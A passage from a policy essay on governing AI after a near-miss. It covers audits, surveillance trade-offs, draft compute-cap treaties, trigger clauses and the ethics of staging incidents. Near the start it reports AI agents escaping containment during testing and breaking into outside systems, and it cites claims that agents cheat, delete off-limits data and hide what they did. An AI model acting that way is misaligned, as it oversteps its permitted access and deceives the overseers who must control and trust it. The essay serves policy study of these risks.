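Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies test and contain their models, liability for harm to others, and security standards for internal testing. Anyone who believes that AI companies cut corners as other firms do can support these measures, even without believing that AI is about to go rogue.

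A kill switch also works only if somebody knows which system to switch off. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it did not know whose model was responsible. The bill included a duty to report incidents, which is one of Klonick's own remedies, but that duty might not have covered an incident that began during testing. Delangue also seems to have preferred disclosure. In early August he called for mandatory public reports of attacks by AI agents but stopped short of supporting the bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* (2026).

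Helen Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, reads the same incident differently, as more than a lapse at one company. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, writes that AI developers had long expected something like it and that the best scientists still do not know how to prevent it. AI agents often find unintended ways to reach a goal, including cheating, deleting data that is off limits and hiding what they have done.

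Toner proposes testing the best models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, with the same tests that now precede a public release. Later, the government could borrow from banking, where teams of examiners work permanently inside major banks, or from biology, where more dangerous germs require stronger containment.

Klonick and Toner largely agree about what to regulate, but they disagree about why the agents got out. That disagreement would matter more later. If the main cause was carelessness, competent audits might be enough for a long time. If nobody knows how to make capable agents stay within limits, audits would catch careless companies but leave a growing risk, and limits on how capable models may become would be easier to justify. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI drew that stronger conclusion and renewed the group's call for an international ban on superintelligent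 AI. The evidence from July fits both views, because OpenAI had weakened its own safeguards and the models also found a previously unknown flaw in outside software. Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta show that the problem was not limited to OpenAI, but they could reflect shared carelessness as easily as a shared technical problem.

The easy remedy is most tempting when a single striking image dominates the news, when the company at fault supplies most of the facts, and when politicians can announce something within days. Internal audits are harder to win support for and would require much more access than a kill switch, since auditors would have to see what companies do with unreleased models. If governments extended these audits to one another's companies, they would face the transparency–security trade-off.

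### What if the monitoring worked?

A shock could also lead to the strong global body that some people want, and Bostrom mentions several ways such a body could do harm. Better surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who thought everything they said was recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government would also be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, there might be no other country left to show that people could live differently.

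Even a small yearly risk of capture adds up. If a permanent body had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of being taken over by people who would never give it up, the chance would be about 5 per cent over ten years and 39 per cent over a century. This is a reason to make the body's powers expire unless governments renew them, though governments may then let them lapse while the danger remains.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that a body protecting "humanity" would serve everyone equally. They fear that a global security elite would act within the existing hierarchy of states and that the interests of the strongest states would be mistaken for everyone's. They also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is direct and close, but a risk is only a condition that could lead to harm later. Because such conditions are everywhere, emergency measures aimed at them would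 have no natural stopping point.

The nuclear rules support part of this criticism, since the countries with nuclear weapons chose which of the IAEA's stricter inspections to accept. Ćirković shares some of the fear of totalitarian rule but thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures would be only as severe as the danger required. That still leaves open who would judge the danger, and governments doing so after a shock might be as wrong as the American government was about Iraq.

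A powerful state might also fail to use its powers for the purpose that justified them. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum essay critical of Bostrom, gives the example of farm subsidies, which economists have long thought wasteful but nearly every country keeps because they benefit a small, politically active group. Similarly, a state that watched everyone could stay rich and powerful without preventing pandemics. One commenter replied that unusually strong surveillance of particular activities might be justified for a limited time and does not require a permanent world state.

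Monitoring can enable more or less repression, depending on what is monitored. Inspectors who count chips or visit enrichment plants learn little about ordinary people's lives, so steps 4 and 5 of the intrusiveness scale mostly threaten governments' secrets. Step 6 can reach private life, and a shock that showed the danger came from small groups would push governments towards it.

Bostrom suggests a technical safeguard called "structured transparency" to make the system harder to abuse. Several independent parties would have to agree before anyone could use the system, and each decision-maker would see only the information that the decision required. But if the United States and China each had to agree to every search, each could block searches of its own laboratories, which is the veto that Baruch tried to abolish in 1946. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a three-quarters vote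 can stop a challenge inspection. This rule avoids the problem but offers less protection against a hostile majority.

Bostrom also considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, since a new danger might allow only days or hours to respond. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. But he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by pre-empting a worse one begun in a panic. The NSA's phone programme is some evidence that panic leads to worse projects, since officials set it up in secret within weeks of an attack. It is also a reason to doubt that a system built for emergencies would stay switched off.

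## What could be prepared before a near-miss happens?

Governments could prepare for a near-miss by drafting a treaty, testing equipment and agreeing on who does what. They wouldn't have to build a surveillance system and hope that nobody switches it on. In 1963, negotiators in Moscow settled a nuclear test ban in ten days, partly because Western governments had drafted one the year before. A few months of alarm about AI would probably lead to monitoring only if at least five things already existed.

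| What is needed | Why it can't wait | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A draft treaty that includes inspectors | Governments under pressure adopt something close to an existing text | Researchers have written drafts, but no government is known to have one |
| A body that can bring rivals together | A new one takes years to build | A yearly UN dialogue and a US–China channel, neither with inspectors |
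| A way to attribute incidents | Rivals will not agree on a remedy if they disagree about the cause | Companies hold the records, and rival governments have no right to see them |
| Tested verification | Officials will not stake their security on untried instruments | Outsiders can spot large data centres, but devices that check what chips are doing still need work |
| Commitments that take effect after a defined event | They get the bargaining and ratification done early | None known between governments |

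A modest treaty could establish the convening body in advance. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from a Canadian think tank, warns that the international community is not prepared for global AI challenges. A framework convention commits states to general aims and regular meetings and leaves hard limits to later protocols, as the Vienna Convention did for ozone in 1985. If a crisis came, states could then agree on a protocol faster because they would not be starting from scratch.

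Verification could also start without a treaty. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, rank customs and financial records as the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, and finally devices built into chips. They also propose requiring cloud companies to report how much computing power each customer uses.

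Bostrom's point that a danger might leave only days to respond also applies to AI chips. A register of data centres would do little to help a despot find dissidents, but it could help a rival choose targets. Each government could therefore keep its register sealed and publish only a digital fingerprint of it, so that nobody could alter the list unnoticed after an incident.

### What the most complete draft would do

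The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit new training runs to 10²⁴ operations and ban anyone from using more than 10²³ operations to retrain a model that predates the treaty. People could keep using the older models, partly because many are free to download and nobody could recall them.

The draft would also restrict research. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could do that in about six days at half its top speed. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban or supervise work on better training methods and more efficient chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This is step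 6 on the intrusiveness scale, but it would apply to a fairly small group. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 such researchers.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member council, each with a veto, and the council could later admit others. A technical body would do the daily work. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared buildings. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector on site had approved it in writing. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

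The council would also have to agree unanimously to any inspection of a suspected secret site, so the United States or China could block a search of its own laboratories. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country rely on its own satellites and spies, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

The threat of force would back all this. A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then call for sanctions or demand that the country give up hardware. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, whether inside or outside the coalition, and the others would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling this out makes the threat more credible. But it is hard to imagine either great power keeping such a promise after an attack on its own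 data centre, and the invasion of Iraq shows that a government can badly misjudge a country it suspects.

They also sketch how governments might get there in stages, as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They would then set up secure lines, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them before reaching the full agreement. The world would use the time gained to work on safety before anyone built AI far beyond human ability. The channel agreed in September 2026 covers one item from the second stage.

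Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their proposal. People would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Some of the powers it creates could help authoritarian governments, though the group thinks an unrestrained race would help those governments more. They accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, and that governments do not yet have the will to sign. They still think a narrower halt would fail, because an American pause alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

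### An earlier draft and what it left open

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had proposed the same upper limit two years before.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Developing, possessing or using any system above 10²⁴ operations | New training above 10²⁴, large-scale retraining of older models, some research |
| Supervised | Systems above 10²¹, by each government | Training above 10²², by American and Chinese inspectors |
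| Who checks | An agency that states would negotiate later | A technical body, plus each country's intelligence services |
| Response to violations | Reports to the UN Security Council and peaceful settlement of disputes | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Emergencies | Governments regularly test plans for halting a training run | The technical body's head can tighten limits at once for 30 days |

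The older text would be easier to sign because it puts off the hardest question, who inspects whom. That also makes it less useful in a crisis, since negotiators would have to settle the question while the alarm faded. The text is also out of date. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ operations, and a ban on possessing them would now cover files on computers all over the world. Somebody needs to revise a draft prepared in advance every year or so.

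The emergency drills are the part of Miotti's proposal most worth keeping. A government that had practised stopping a training run would know how long it takes, and could promise a rival that it would stop one.

### Commitments that wait for an event

A commitment with a trigger is a promise to do something specific if a defined event occurs. The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in London in 1936 contained one. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any party to the 1922 Washington treaty refused to accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose.

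Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if another party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Iran's allies on the Council therefore could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

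Governments may accept a duty that applies only after an incident, even if they would refuse one that applies immediately. Suppose a government rates the drawbacks of inspections at 6 points and their benefits at 4 points today, but at 10 after a serious AI incident. It would refuse inspections now, but it could agree to a clause that admits inspectors only after such an incident, because the clause has almost no drawbacks beforehand and leaves the government 4 points better off afterwards. A government that thinks AI is safe can sign too, since it expects the clause never to take effect. However, legislators would have to ratify the clause in calm times, and a government could still break its word after an incident.

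A test result could be the trigger instead of an accident. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, public AI safety institutes would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and governments would have to pause its development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. But the tests are immature. The UK's institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues report that one researcher suggested working backwards from a result that would convince a sceptic, such as one from a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon.

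### One clause, worked through

The clause below is invented. It assumes that the United States, China and some other countries have already signed a short treaty.

| Part of the clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Threshold | An AI system breaks into computers in at least two countries without anyone instructing it to |
| Who certifies it | Nine experts (three American, three Chinese, three from other members) decide by majority within ten days of a complaint |
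| What begins automatically | On complaint, developers preserve their records and open them to the experts. On certification, members start no training run above 10²⁶ operations and let inspectors count chips in declared data centres |
| When it lapses | After 90 days, unless the members, including both the United States and China, vote to extend it |

The July 2026 break-ins would probably have met this threshold, because OpenAI's agents entered systems in the United States and Australia. Some governments would call the threshold too low, but a clause that required deaths or heavy damage would exclude every true near-miss.

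No country's three experts could certify or block an event on their own. The panel would still make mistakes. Suppose governments file 20 complaints a year, two of them about genuine events, and the panel certifies 90 per cent of genuine events and 10 per cent of the others. It would certify 1.8 of each a year on average, so half of all pauses would be unjustified. If it wrongly certified only 1 per cent, that share would fall to about 9 per cent. Members would soon abandon a clause that was wrong half the time, so the experts need the developers' records before they vote.

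The time limit makes the clause easier to sign. Similarly, the emergency limits in Scher and colleagues' draft lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. The alternative is to keep the limits until some condition has been met. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) explains that this is difficult because companies would work to satisfy the letter of any condition, and people who wanted the limits to stay could try to prevent anyone from meeting it. None of the arms and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out when development would be safe, with a right to leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and a departing country would have to hand over or disable its large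 chip clusters.

A rival could exploit the example clause by secretly steering an American company's agent into foreign systems and then filing a complaint. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, so three 90-day pauses could erase the gap if China kept improving its methods while large training runs stopped. A country could also hide incidents at home, and its companies would want to, because admitting one would halt their own work. The clause could discourage this by shortening the pause for a country that reports its own incident within three days.

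The simplest way for developers to get around the 90-day pause would be to wait it out, collecting data and installing chips in the meantime, then start a larger run on day 91. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so even one begun on the first day of the pause would not be ready until about a month after it ended. A longer pause, or a ban on adding chips during it, would partly close this loophole but would be harder to get signed.

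### Should anyone plan around a warning shot?

Supporters of preparation argue that a little work beforehand could make a big difference because the response to a shock is not predetermined. Early proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, for example, might have led governments either to ban the riskiest research or to expand it in secret. Whoever had an explanation and a proposal ready in the first few days might have decided which. *If Anyone Builds It* also calls for people to mobilise now so that they can use any warning that comes, but it calls it a fantasy that a big enough shock would bring the world to its senses. It says that a minimal response, or one that backfired disastrously, would not be surprising.

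Another group thinks leaders can be persuaded without a shock, because most people either don't understand the danger or aren't paying attention, and both problems can be fixed. Job losses could also turn voters against AI without any disaster. They often point out that after 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want nuclear disarmament and disagreed only on the details. But disagreement over those details sank the Baruch Plan. A stronger argument is that planning around a shock wastes the years before it, when AI developers are easier to monitor because fewer people have the tools.

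Some people doubt that preparation matters while a major power refuses to take part. They can point out that the anthrax letters of 2001 did not revive the biological weapons protocol. Some scholars find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Good drafting alone will not change President Trump's mind about "globalist regulation."

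Refusals do end, though, and when Khrushchev dropped his in 1963, a draft treaty already existed. Drafting and testing cost very little next to what AI companies spend, so even a small chance that both governments will be willing at the same time would justify the work. But governments can't rely on that chance, so incident reports, audits and a national register of chips seem the best place to begin, because they are useful even if a rival never agrees to anything.

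### Why nobody should help one along

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe say they hope for a smaller disaster first. It is reasonable to think a minor accident next year would be better than a huge one later, while still having a duty to prevent both. But hoping for the accident treats the people who would die in it as a means of persuading everyone else, and it would be hard to justify to their families, who could ask why nobody had tried harder to explain the danger. Such a hope could also make people careless, which matters most if they work on safety, and the accident might not stay small.

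Exaggerating an incident harms fewer people, but it can make the next warning harder to believe. Researchers who believe the danger is extreme have a motive to present an ambiguous test result as proof of it. After the American and British governments went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist, many people stopped believing such claims. When Syria did use nerve gas near Damascus in August 2013, the House of Commons voted against military action, and the prime minister, David Cameron, conceded that Iraq had poisoned public opinion.

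Staging an incident would be worse on both counts. It would be a crime, and it could get out of hand, as OpenAI's test did in July even though the company was trying to keep its agents contained. A government might retaliate against the wrong country before investigators learned that the incident was staged. Investigators might well find out, and anyone who wanted to dismiss a genuine incident could then call it another fake. States also remember that staged incidents have served as excuses for war, as when German agents faked a Polish attack on a radio station at Gleiwitz in 1939.

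None of this rules out showing people the danger openly. Researchers can publish experiments that rivals can repeat, and writers can describe a disaster in a story that everyone knows is fiction. Governments could hold the emergency drills that Miotti proposed, announce them in advance and invite each other's officials to watch. The visitors would see how quickly the other side could stop a training run.
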